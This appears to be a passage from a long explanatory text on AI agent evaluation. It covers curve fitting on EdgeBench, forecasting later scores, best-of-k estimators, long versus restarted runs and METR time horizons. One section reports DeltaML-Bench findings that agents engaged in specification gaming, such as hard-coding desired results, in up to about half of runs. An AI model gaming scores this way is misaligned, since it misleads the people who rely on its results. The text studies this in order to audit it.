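| Which to run if the deadline could be anything from an hour to a day, with each doubling equally likely | Log-time area from hour 1 | A |
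| Which to run until it reaches 0.50 | Time to target | A |
| Which to run until it reaches 0.60 | Time to target | B |
| Which run to extend from 12 to 24 hours | Gain per doubling | B |
| Which to pay for if a full score is worth $1,000 and waiting is free | Score net of cost | B |

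## Fitting score curves and forecasting later progress

Someone deciding at hour 12 whether to extend a run to hour 24 has to estimate how much the score will improve. One way is to fit a formula to the score curve so far and extend it. *EdgeBench* does this for each model's average score over 134 tasks and claims that these averages follow a law.

### The log-sigmoid

The formula is

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid/*t*)^β)

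where *S*(*t*) is the average best-so-far score after *t* hours. *S*max is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. The score reaches half of the ceiling at time *t*mid. The exponent β controls how tightly progress clusters around that time. The curve is called a *log-sigmoid* because it forms a symmetric S when the time axis is logarithmic.

Suppose *S*max is 60, *t*mid is 2 hours and β is 0.8. The score is then 60/2 = 30 at hour 2, 60/(1 + (2/12)^0.8) = 48.4 at hour 12 and 52.8 at hour 24. The score rises by about 8 points between hours 2 and 4, but only about 4 between hours 12 and 24.

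With these values, the score reaches 10% of the ceiling after 8 minutes and 90% after 31 hours. If β were 1.6, it would reach 10% after 30 minutes and 90% after 8 hours.

The formula can also be written as

*S* / (*S*max − *S*) = (*t*/*t*mid)^β

The left side is the ratio of points gained to points still missing. Each doubling of the time multiplies this ratio by 2^β, or 1.74 in the example, so it rises from 30/30 at hour 2 to 38.1/21.9 at hour 4.

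### The fits and the forecast

The EdgeBench team fitted the formula to the average curves of five models and measured the fit with *R*², the share of variation in the scores that a curve accounts for. A perfect fit has an *R*² of 1.

| Length of the runs | Tasks | Models | Lowest *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 134 | 5 | 0.997 |
| 28 hours | 80 | 4 | 0.993 |
| 72 hours | 18 | 2 | 0.993 |

The formula also fits each of the six task areas separately, although the averages are noisier in areas with few tasks.

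These fits use the whole curve, so they don't show whether the formula can predict later scores. To test this, the team fitted the formula to the first 6.5 hours of the 12-hour average curves and compared its predictions for the remaining 5.5 hours with the actual scores. The typical (root-mean-square) error was below 1 point out of 100 for every model, including GPT-5.4, which had service interruptions.

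This is a real forecast, but not a very hard one, because the averages rose little after hour 6. The gains by hour 12 ranged from 2.0 points (DeepSeek V4 Pro) to 4.5 points (GLM-5.1), so predicting no change from hour 6 would have missed the final averages by those amounts. A harder test would fit the first 12 hours of the 72-hour runs and predict the other 60.

The ceiling is much less certain than the scores inside the window. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 at hour 2, 45.7 at hour 4 and 48.1 at hour 6. Solving the formula for these three values gives a ceiling of about 52 and a forecast of 50.4 for hour 12, when the actual average was 51.3. Using the values from hours 2, 6 and 12 instead raises the ceiling to about 55. The team's fits use many more points and should be steadier, but the team warns against treating *S*max as an absolute limit. With more time, an agent may manage parts of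 a task that it couldn't do before.

### How a wrong curve can have a high *R*²

An average over 402 runs that can only rise will be smooth, and many smooth rising curves resemble each other. The EdgeBench team compared the log-sigmoid with four other formulas, combining the errors from the 12-, 28- and 72-hour averages:

| Curve | Typical error in points |
|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.390 |
| Log-probit | 0.398 |
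| Log-Gompertz | 0.402 |
| Weibull | 0.404 |
| Straight line against the logarithm of time | 0.717 |

The first four curves are S-shaped and have three parameters each. They differ by at most 0.014 points, far too little to choose between them. The straight line fits clearly worse, though it also has one fewer parameter. The comparison therefore supports the claim that progress slows even on a logarithmic time axis, but not that it follows a log-sigmoid in particular. The team accepts that the data can't distinguish the log-sigmoid from the log-probit, and prefers the log-sigmoid for theoretical reasons.

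The invented curve from above shows that a high *R*² is weak evidence that a fitted curve is correct. The table compares the invented curve with two wrong ones. One is a Weibull curve that matches it at hours 2, 6 and 12. The other is the straight line against the logarithm of time that best fits the scores at every half-hour up to hour 12.

| Time | Log-sigmoid | Weibull | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
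| 1 hour | 21.9 | 22.5 | 22.7 |
| 2 hours | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 |
| 4 hours | 38.1 | 38.0 | 37.5 |
| 12 hours | 48.4 | 48.4 | 49.3 |
| 24 hours | 52.8 | 51.9 | 56.8 |
| 72 hours | 56.8 | 53.3 | 68.5 |
| Ceiling | 60 | 53.4 | none |

The straight line has an *R*² of 0.997 over the first 12 hours, as high as EdgeBench's lowest value for that window, but its prediction for hour 72 is almost 12 points too high. The Weibull curve is nearly indistinguishable from the log-sigmoid until hour 12, but its ceiling is more than 6 points lower. Any of the three formulas could fill in a missing score at hour 9, but for predicting the third day, the choice of formula matters more than how closely it fits the first 12 hours.

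### How solved parts could unlock others

The EdgeBench team prefers the log-sigmoid because of a theory of how agents make progress. The theory treats a task as a collection of small parts, such as passing a test or proving a lemma, that each earn some of the score. Solving some parts makes others easier to solve. For example, an agent can only debug a program usefully once the program runs.

The derivation has four steps:

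1. An unsolved part becomes solved at random, at a rate proportional to the total help it gets from the solved parts.
2. If help is spread fairly evenly over the task, the speed of progress depends only on how many pairs there are of one solved and one unsolved part. With ten equal parts, there are 1 × 9 = 9 such pairs when one part is solved, 5 × 5 = 25 when five are, and 9 × 1 = 9 when nine are. If *x* is the share of the reachable score that the agent has earned, progress is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*).
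3. Harder parts take disproportionately more searching. Suppose each level of difficulty takes twice as much search as the one before. An agent that searches at a constant rate might finish the first four levels after 1, 3, 7 and 15 hours. Each new level then takes roughly as long as all earlier ones together, so the difficulty reached grows with the logarithm of time.
4. Together these give d*x*/d(ln *t*) = β*x*(1 − *x*), and solving this equation gives the log-sigmoid.

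Under this theory, the score curve for a single task doesn't have to be smooth. If a task has only a few large parts, its score stays flat for long periods and then jumps. *EdgeBench* shows examples of steady improvement, fast early gains followed by a plateau, and a breakthrough after a long time without progress. In the gravitational-wave run, GPT-5.5 raised its best score by about 5 points between hours 1 and 4, to 52.3, and by another 7 in the following hour. A smooth curve fitted at hour 4 would probably have missed that jump. The team argues that averaging over many tasks removes such irregularities, and the fit did improve steadily as the average included more tasks.

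But averaging produces a single log-sigmoid only if the tasks have similar midpoints and similar values of β. Suppose an agent has earned 10% of the reachable score on one task and 90% on another. For the average score of 50%, the formula predicts progress at a rate of 0.25β, but the actual rate is 0.09β on each task and so on average too. The average curve can still be S-shaped, but its slope depends on how much the tasks differ as well as on the agent's speed. EdgeBench's examples suggest that its tasks do differ in this way, since some models make most of their gains early on one task and late on another.

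The theory can also fail if a task depends entirely on one difficult step, or if progress follows a fixed schedule, such as data that arrive once a day. The team lists these limits and presents the theory as one sufficient explanation of the curve.

A simpler process could produce the same average curve. Suppose every run makes a single jump from 0 to its final score, and nothing the agent does earlier helps. If the jumps come at different times, the average still rises smoothly. It is exactly a log-sigmoid if the logarithms of the jump times follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped and looks much like the normal distribution. So the fit alone can't show that solving some parts unlocks others. The team has better evidence for this: one continuous run did better than repeated fresh starts with the same total time. This suggests that earlier work helps, but not that it helps in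 proportion to *x*(1 − *x*).

One could also test the theory by finding where progress per doubling of time is fastest. The log-sigmoid and log-probit rise fastest at 50% of the ceiling, the log-Gompertz at about 37% and the Weibull at about 63%. Both three-point calculations for Claude Opus 4.8 give a halfway point of around 50 minutes, so most of a 12-hour run falls on the flattening part of the curve. The part that would best separate the formulas is over within the first hour or two, so scoring more often at the start would help more with this question than longer runs.

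### Does learning speed double every three months?

EdgeBench also compares models released between September 2025 and May 2026. It defines *learning speed* as the number of points an agent gains in two hours, averaged over tasks:

learning speed = best score after two hours − score of the first attempt

A model that knows more at the start could get a high score without learning anything during the run. To reduce this problem, the team used only 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, with an average of 6.9 points. Each model made three runs per task. The team then took the two best models available at each release date and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their learning speeds. The fitted learning speed doubles about every three months.

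GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had about eight times the learning speed of GPT-5-Codex, which came out 221 days earlier. Learning speed therefore doubled about every 74 days between the two releases, somewhat faster than the fitted line.

The models almost certainly improved a lot over this period. The team found that some newer models submit more often, but newer models also improve their best score with a larger share of their submissions, so more frequent submissions can't fully explain the improvement.

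It is less clear that the models learn faster. Two models can do equally well on their first attempts even if one learned a better method in training, because it may not use that method until an hour in. A higher ceiling also counts as faster learning. If two agents start near 0 and both take two hours to get halfway to their ceilings, an agent with a ceiling of 60 has twice the learning speed of one with a ceiling of 30. And since the budget is in hours, a model that writes faster can do more work before time runs out. "Two-hour gain" would be a more neutral name than "learning speed".

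The doubling time also rests on little evidence, covering about eight months and only 18 tasks. When early gains are small, small errors in them greatly change the growth ratio. If the early gain was 3 points instead of 2, a later gain of 16 is about five times as large instead of eight. The trend also can't continue for long on this scale. First attempts score about 7 points out of 100, so an agent can gain at most 93. A gain of 20 points could double twice, to 80, but not a third time. A later slowdown might therefore reflect the scale's upper limit rather than the models.

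### Forecasts for single runs and groups of runs

Users of an agent usually see one run, not an average over 402. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such a run can be predicted. The paper mainly studies language model training, where a researcher watches the first part of a curve and decides whether to continue, but it also applies the same test to agents' progress curves from 13 public sources. Nine of these, including EdgeBench, count towards the totals. The paper excludes the others for reasons such as having only one test task or having been public before the forecasting models were trained.

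In the test, the forecaster sees a run up to 5, 10, 15 or 20% of its budget, with at least three scored evaluations. It then predicts the best-so-far score at each later tenth of the budget. Zhao and colleagues compare its error with that of simply repeating the last value:

skill = 1 − forecast's error / error of repeating the last value

If repeating the last value misses by 6 points and the forecast misses by 3, the skill is 0.5. A forecast that is only as accurate as repeating the last value has a skill of 0, and a less accurate one has a negative skill. The published totals combine the error ratios from many runs with a geometric mean.

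In tests, three language models and LC-PFN, a program for extending learning curves, forecast later scores no better than repeating the last value. Across 47 test tasks from the eight sources that publish every evaluation, skill relative to that baseline was −0.11 for GPT-5.6 Sol, −0.05 for Claude Opus 5 and −0.08 for LC-PFN, and all three uncertainty ranges include 0. On EdgeBench's own runs, GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of −0.06 and LC-PFN 0.02. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the task description and other details raised its error by 27%.

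Results varied between sources. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill above 0.4 on runs of Gome, an agent for machine-learning tasks. However, that source measures progress as a share of the finished run, which is unknown until the run ends.

The totals overstate the forecasters' accuracy because they leave out runs that never improved after the cut. For these runs, repeating the last value gives an error of 0, which makes the ratio undefined. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted a noticeable gain in 81% of these cases and Claude Opus 5 in 85%, compared with 25% for LC-PFN.

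Agents A and B show why forecasting later progress is hard. At 20% of their 24 hours, A has a score of 0.50 and will never improve, while B has 0.10 and will reach 0.60. A forecaster could not tell this from the two curves up to that point. Training loss (the model's prediction error) is much more regular, because an optimiser changes the model in many small steps. GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of 0.66 on loss curves.

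This doesn't contradict EdgeBench's forecast, which used averages over 402 runs and data from 54% of the budget instead of 20% or less. Zhao and colleagues also didn't test the log-sigmoid. But a formula with three parameters is unlikely to do much better on a curve like B's, which has only one step that early in the budget.

Forecasts became useful when Zhao and colleagues showed the models all runs of a task together. This part of the study covers 100 test tasks from six sources and 2,037 runs, each cut at 20% of its budget. The models predicted the median score of each group of runs at later times. Zhao and colleagues also ranked the tasks by the models' predicted rise in the median by the end, and compared this ranking with the ranking by actual gains using the *Spearman correlation*, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

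| Forecaster | Skill for the group's median | Correlation with the ranking by actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Statistical estimate from the spread of scores so far | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| ExtraTrees, a method using many decision trees, trained on other sources | −0.11 | 0.54 |
| LC-PFN applied to each run | 0.11 | 0.23 |

The language models predicted the median no better than the simple statistical estimate, but they were better at identifying which tasks still had room for improvement. This advantage came from the curves: without them, GPT-5.6 Sol's correlation fell to −0.15, while swapping in another task's description made little difference. Its correlation also rose with the number of runs per task, from 0.42 with two runs to 0.50 with four and 0.63 with eight.

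Claude Opus 5's advantage over ExtraTrees is less certain than the gap between 0.72 and 0.54 suggests. The uncertainty ranges overlap, Zhao and colleagues didn't test the difference directly, and ExtraTrees did as well as Claude Opus 5 when only 10% of the budget was visible. The result also may not hold for other kinds of research, because 85 of the 100 tasks come from two sources, EdgeBench and AlgoTune.

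A benchmark team with money for more runs could use such a ranking to choose tasks. The ranking is less useful for choosing which agent to continue, because a group can contain runs by several models. It is also a poor guide to the best result a group will reach. In forecasts of the highest score in each group, GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of −0.07 and Claude Opus 5 had a skill of 0.03, so a developer who plans to keep only the best of several runs would do about as well by assuming that the current best score won't improve.

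## One long run or several short ones

Someone with 24 hours of machine time can let an agent work for the full 24 hours, or start it from scratch six times for four hours each and keep the best result. In general, a budget of *T* allows one run of length *T* or *k* runs of length *T*/*k*. With enough machines, the short runs can happen in parallel, so the user waits only *T*/*k*.

One 24-hour run and six four-hour runs give different curves for the same agent. Agent A scored 0.50 at both hour 4 and hour 24 of its recorded run, so six four-hour runs would each end at 0.50 if they all went the same way. Runs vary by chance, though, so the best of six would probably score higher, and restarting would use the 20 hours in which A otherwise makes no progress. Agent B would do much worse with short runs, because it scores only 0.10 at hour 4 and needs 16 hours to reach 0.60.

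### Estimating the best of *k* runs

For pass/fail tasks, evaluators report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* independent runs succeeds. Suppose an evaluator has recorded *n* runs of a task, of which *c* succeeded. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*. Each of these groups is an equally fair sample of *k* runs, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of them contain only failures, so

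pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

For continuous scores, the matching quantity is *best-of-k*, the expected highest score among *k* runs. Sort the scores from the lowest, *v*₁, to the highest, *v*ₙ. Score *v*ᵢ is the best of its group if the other *k* − 1 members all come from the *i* − 1 runs below it, which is true of C(*i* − 1, *k* − 1) groups. Therefore

best-of-k = (sum of *v*ᵢ × C(*i* − 1, *k* − 1) over all *i*) / C(*n*, *k*)

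Suppose five six-hour runs score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.40. Of the ten possible pairs of runs, four have a best score of 0.7, three have a best score of 0.5 and three have a best score of 0.3, so the expected best of two runs is (4 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.52.

| Runs (*k*) | Total hours | Expected best score | pass@k with a pass mark of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
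| 2 | 12 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.70 | 1 |

A single 12-hour run is the better use of the time only if it scores more than 0.52 on average. The last row depends entirely on one lucky run, so an evaluator who wants a best-of-5 figure should record considerably more than five runs.

The simpler formula 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)^*k* gives 0.64 instead of 0.70 for two runs, which is too low because it allows the same recorded run to appear twice in a pair. *Show Your Work* (2019), which proposed reporting the expected best validation score for each number of settings tried, also samples with repeats and would put the best of two at 0.50. But the unbiased formula isn't always more accurate. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compared three estimators in simulations, and one of the two biased ones had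 the smallest overall error because the unbiased one varied more.

Evaluators should compute pass@k for each task before averaging. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a small language model succeeds on 27% of its attempts at 128 maths problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The measured success rates for each problem give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

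### Choosing the winner

These formulas assume a perfect selector. A real user must choose a run without seeing the hidden-test scores, and must pay for all *k* runs and for the selection. In the example, the worse run of a pair scores 0.28 on average. A selector that picks the better run 75% of the time would therefore average 0.75 × 0.52 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 0.46, achieving half of the possible gain over a single run. Picking at random would average 0.40, the same as a single run, but at twice the cost.

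*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed how much repeated attempts can help. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, an open-weight DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. Five DeepSeek attempts per problem solved 29.6% and cost $10.80 in total, while one GPT-4o attempt per problem solved 24.0% and cost $39. However, the benchmark's own tests were used to identify the correct attempts, and a developer with a new bug usually doesn't have those tests yet.

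If the selector sometimes accepts wrong answers, more runs help only up to a point. Iyengar derives a formula for a selector that accepts or rejects each run and then submits one of the accepted runs at random:

probability of submitting a correct answer = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

Here *N* is the number of runs, *s* is the chance that the selector accepts a run, and *a* is the chance that a run is both correct and accepted. For example, if 30% of runs are correct and the selector accepts 90% of the correct runs and 10% of the wrong ones, *a* is 0.27 and *s* is 0.34.

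| Runs | Chance that at least one is correct | Chance of submitting a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.79 |

On a harder task, where only 5% of runs are correct, the same selector can't get above 0.32. So extra runs help least on the tasks the agent finds hardest. Using several language models as judges may not solve this, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of maths problems, a third of the wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of eight judges.

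Another option is to combine the runs. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) uses another agent to search the records of all the runs and write a new answer. On search and research tasks, this beat existing methods of combining runs by up to 5.3 points on average. The extra agent uses at most as much compute as one more run, so a fair comparison would count this method as up to *k* + 1 runs.

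### Continuing or starting again

*EdgeBench* compares the two plans directly, using Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. In one condition, the agent worked for 12 hours without a break and kept its files and the feedback on its submissions. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, each from scratch, and only the best result counted. The continuous score is the average of three runs per task, and the restart score comes from the best-of-k formula above. After 12 hours, continuous work scored 43.0 and restarts scored 36.1.

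The earlier formula for the best of *n* noisy measurements also applies to runs with normally distributed scores. The best of two runs is expected to be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of six 1.27. Restarts therefore had a considerable advantage from luck, but continuous work still did better. The comparison covers only one model, though, and two hours may be too short for these tasks.

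Longer runs hardly helped a weaker model. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on an EdgeBench task about classifying the nodes of a graph. The model's average score was 52.0 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. The standard deviation between runs was about 12 points, so the better of two six-hour runs should score around 59 on average.

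Whether to continue or restart therefore depends on where the agent is on its curve. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) provides a way to find the point where restarting becomes better. Among *n* + *m* independent runs by the same agent, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of *n* runs beats the best of *m* with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). In Elo, the rating system used in chess, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Restarting therefore gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in budget, whatever the task. An agent should restart once its rating during a single run grows more slowly than that.

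Liu and colleagues tested four agents on 14 tasks with up to 100 million tokens per run. At first, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget, but in the combined results all four had fallen below that rate by the end. On a shape-packing task, splitting 100 million tokens among three runs beat one long run by 264 points and ten short runs by 355, margins that correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. The best run length could be very different for other tasks. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) mentions a run on a GPU task that made its last improvement after 231 million tokens.

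A restart can also keep some of the earlier work. *EdgeBench* tested a harness that gives the model a fresh context at least every two hours but keeps its files and a progress log. Over 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with this harness and 42.6 in one continuing session, and GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 and 26.1. Both models scored slightly higher with the harness, which suggests that the agent's files and notes preserve most of what is useful from earlier work. Parallel runs can share notes too. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, ten teams of ten agents with a shared forum beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks.

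### Four runs of 6 hours or two of 12

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) asked agents to improve on the published results of 48 machine-learning papers, starting from each paper's own code. A run succeeds if it beats the published result. The study compared four runs of up to 6 hours per task with two runs of up to 12 hours, using two models and two harnesses: Modular, which is based on METR's, and ARG, which searches a tree of solutions.

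They also checked for *specification gaming*, which means raising the score by illegitimate means, such as writing the desired result directly into the code.

| Agent | Successful runs, 4 × 6 hours | Successful runs, 2 × 12 hours | Runs with gaming, 4 × 6 hours | Runs with gaming, 2 × 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with ARG | 33.9% | 49.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with Modular | 9.4% | 15.6% | 10.9% | 9.4% |
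| Claude Sonnet 4 with ARG | 30.2% | 19.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with Modular | 24.5% | 22.9% | 33.3% | 47.9% |

With the longer limit, GPT-5 succeeded in a larger share of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in a smaller share. GPT-5's average improvement over the published results barely changed with ARG (10.3% and 10.1%). Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 6.2% to 5.4% with ARG and from 3.2% to 1.8% with Modular.

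The shorter limit allows twice as many runs, so the success rate per run doesn't settle which plan is better. GPT-5 with ARG succeeded at least once on 62.5% of the tasks with four short runs and on 56.2% with two long ones. The difference is only three tasks and could easily be luck. Someone who can tell which runs succeeded might slightly prefer four short runs, but someone who will use the first result should prefer a long run.

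Both plans also used less time than their limits allowed. GPT-5 with ARG stopped after an average of 2.4 hours under the 6-hour limit and 3.4 hours under the 12-hour limit, so it used 9.6 hours per task in the first plan and 6.8 in the second. Claude Sonnet 4 with ARG stopped after an average of 1.7 hours under the 6-hour limit and 0.8 hours under the 12-hour limit, so it can't have done worse for lack of time. Moukpe and colleagues don't claim that the limit caused any of the differences.

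Cheating is a particular problem for best-of-k, because a selector that uses only scores will favour the runs that cheat. If each run independently has a one-in-three chance of cheating, and cheating always gives the highest score, the best of four will be a cheating run 80% of the time. The selector therefore needs an audit as well as a score. The audit in DeltaML-Bench checks the code, the training logs and the full record of the run, but nobody has measured how often it is wrong.

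### When more work doesn't help

Results on General AgentBench are less encouraging for both plans. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark from 496 existing tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use for *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*. To test longer runs, they made the agent continue whenever it tried to stop, until its history reached a set length. As that length increased, scores usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, and some fell from the start. Individual tasks often switched between solved and unsolved. Scores could be higher when the agent summarised its progress or received feedback from GPT-5, but they still levelled off or fell.

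Li and colleagues tested parallel work by comparing pass@k with the results of three ways of choosing one run. Increasing the number of runs from one to four raised pass@k by about 50% on average. But the agents gained much less when they judged their own runs, compared them in pairs or took a majority vote, and choosing from more runs sometimes made the result worse. GPT-5 was generally a worse judge of the runs than the models that had produced them.

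These results are compatible with EdgeBench's rising curves, which can't fall because they show the best score so far. In General AgentBench, the agent has no score to guide it, and when made to continue it can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Its models are also from 2025 and may handle long histories worse than newer ones.

### Do benchmarks give agents too little work?

Joel Becker of METR argued in 2026 that agents would score much higher on many benchmarks if they could do an "adequate" amount of work. By this he means letting an agent use tokens until it stops improving or, for those who care about cost, until it costs more than a human would. In WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning problems, each agent run costs at most a few dollars, while a person would need a few hours, worth hundreds of dollars. In PaperBench, people scored about twice as high as the best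 agent, but they had four times as long and their score was the best of three attempts.

Becker answers the objection that single runs level off by arguing that a harness can run many short attempts and keep the best one, as in METR's RE-Bench, where agents can see their scores.

This is right in principle, but the gain depends on how much scores differ between runs. If a run costs $3, then $300 buys 100 runs, and with normally distributed scores the best of them should be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.05, that is a gain of 0.13, and the first ten runs provide 0.08 of it. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, 20 runs gave 60% to 94% of the gain from about 100, depending on the task.

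The argument also depends on having a reliable way to choose among runs. It is convincing for tasks like making a program faster, where the agent can measure the speedup and check that the output is correct. It is weaker for PaperBench, where graders apply a detailed rubric after the run, and for tasks like those in General AgentBench. A low score on these tasks may still understate what the model could do, but running it more times won't necessarily give the user a better result. Raising the time limit alone may not help either, since many agents in DeltaML-Bench stopped long before reaching theirs.

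### The spread between runs

Two agents can have the same average curve and still suit different users. If both average 0.40, an agent that scores 0.40 every time is safer for someone who can run it only once, while an agent that scores from 0.2 to 0.7 is better for someone who can run it twice and recognise the better result. On an EdgeBench task about formalising a mathematical proof, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent did better than a team of ten Qwen agents, but its scores varied little between runs. Wang and colleagues could run eight Qwen teams for the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol runs, and the best team scored 52.0, compared with 47.9 for the best GPT-5.6 Sol run.

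Evaluators can show the spread between runs by plotting each run or a band that covers the middle half of them. *Beyond Final Scores* reports both the average and the best of three runs. A confidence interval for the mean differs from a band for the runs because it narrows as the evaluator adds data, while the spread between runs does not.

Confidence intervals have to allow for runs on the same task being more alike than runs on different tasks. With *m* tasks and *r* runs per task, the standard error of the average score is

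√(σ_task²/*m* + σ_run²/(*m* × *r*))

where σ_task is the standard deviation of the tasks' true averages and σ_run is the standard deviation between runs on one task. Suppose these are 0.25 and 0.20. The table shows the standard error for several designs.

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 3 runs each | 0.062 |
| The same 60 runs, wrongly treated as independent | 0.041 |
| 20 tasks, 12 runs each | 0.057 |
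| 80 tasks, 3 runs each | 0.031 |

Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the error, but quadrupling the runs per task barely reduces it. Extra runs help more if the evaluator only wants to know how the agent does on these 20 tasks, because the first term then disappears. In that case, the error with three runs per task is 0.026.

A *bootstrap* estimates such errors by repeatedly drawing samples from the recorded data and recalculating the result each time. The evaluator should choose what to draw based on the question. Liu and colleagues draw whole runs within each task, so their intervals reflect random variation between runs but not the choice of tasks. Moukpe and colleagues draw whole tasks, which is better for predicting results on similar new tasks. For a score curve, the evaluator should always keep all the scores from a run together, because the score at hour 6 depends on the score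 at hour 5.

When comparing two agents or two budgets on the same tasks, the evaluator should compute the difference on each task and then sample from those differences. Otherwise, variation in task difficulty can hide a small but consistent advantage.

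## Comparing agents with people at equal time or cost

A score of 0.50 after 12 hours is easier to interpret if we know what a skilled person would have achieved in the same time or for the same money. This comparison requires a curve of score against time or cost for people as well as for the agent. If the two curves cross, whether the agent or the person scores higher depends on the budget.

### Two early comparisons

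METR's RE-Bench (2024) recorded both curves on seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering. One task is to repair a language model after someone has scrambled the numbers it uses to represent words. Another is to use small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human experts had eight hours per task and aimed for the highest possible score. They could use AI tools, so they may have scored higher than they would have alone.

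Agents in 2024 did better than people at small budgets and worse at large ones. They quickly found some improvement, but people made better use of additional hours. The agents' results at large budgets also depend on whether they make one long run or several short ones.

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *PaperBench* when they compared an agent with people at replicating machine-learning papers. They recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning, and collected three independent attempts at each of four papers. The participants worked part-time for up to four weeks, usually with the same type of GPU as the agent, and could use assistants such as ChatGPT. After a week, the researchers graded the attempts and extended only the best one for each paper. Timesheets recorded the working hours, including hours when an experiment ran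 unattended. The agent was OpenAI's o1, in a harness that kept it working for 36 hours.

o1 was ahead at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and overtook o1 after 24 hours. On the three papers with 48 hours of human work, the people scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%.

The comparison favours the people in one respect, because their score is the best of three attempts while o1's is the average of three runs. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three is expected to be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The 48 hours also seem to leave out the work on the two attempts that stopped after a week.

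o1 lost to the people at 36 hours but would probably have won at equal cost. A 12-hour run cost about $400 in model use, so 36 hours would cost around $1,200. At $150 an hour, that pays for eight hours of a person's work, and the people were still behind after eight hours.

Newer agents score much higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average in the main PaperBench experiment, at 21.0%. Chen and colleagues report that two versions of AiScientist scored 56.6% and 61.1% on one of the 20 papers. A score on one paper can't be compared with a human average on three others, but the lead humans had in 2025 is weak evidence about how they compare with 2026 agents.

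### How METR calculates a time horizon

Recording a full curve for people on every task is expensive. METR's time horizon needs only one number per task, the time people take to complete it. The method has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed after one hour and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks, METR's researchers estimate the time instead.
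2. METR turns the agent's result into a pass or a fail. On RE-Bench, the agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours, and the task counts as eight hours long.
3. The agent attempts each task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

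The curve is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 1/2. The exponent β controls how quickly the agent's chances fall as tasks get longer. For an invented agent with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86, the curve predicts:

| Human time for the task | Agent's chance of success |
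|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

The horizon at 80% success is therefore a fifth of the horizon at 50%, a ratio typical of the models Kwa and colleagues tested. The best of these, o3, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. Across models released from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

An agent with a two-hour horizon is predicted to succeed on about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success on any one of them may be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) argues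 that the whole fitted curve is a more complete summary than its 50% point.

The horizon also does not compare agents with people at equal budgets. It is measured in the hours a person would need, and an agent that completes a two-hour task is typically several times faster than a person. The method does not set a common budget for agents and people, so two agents with the same horizon can cost very different amounts to run. The limit on an agent's tokens can also affect its horizon.

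### What counts as a two-hour task

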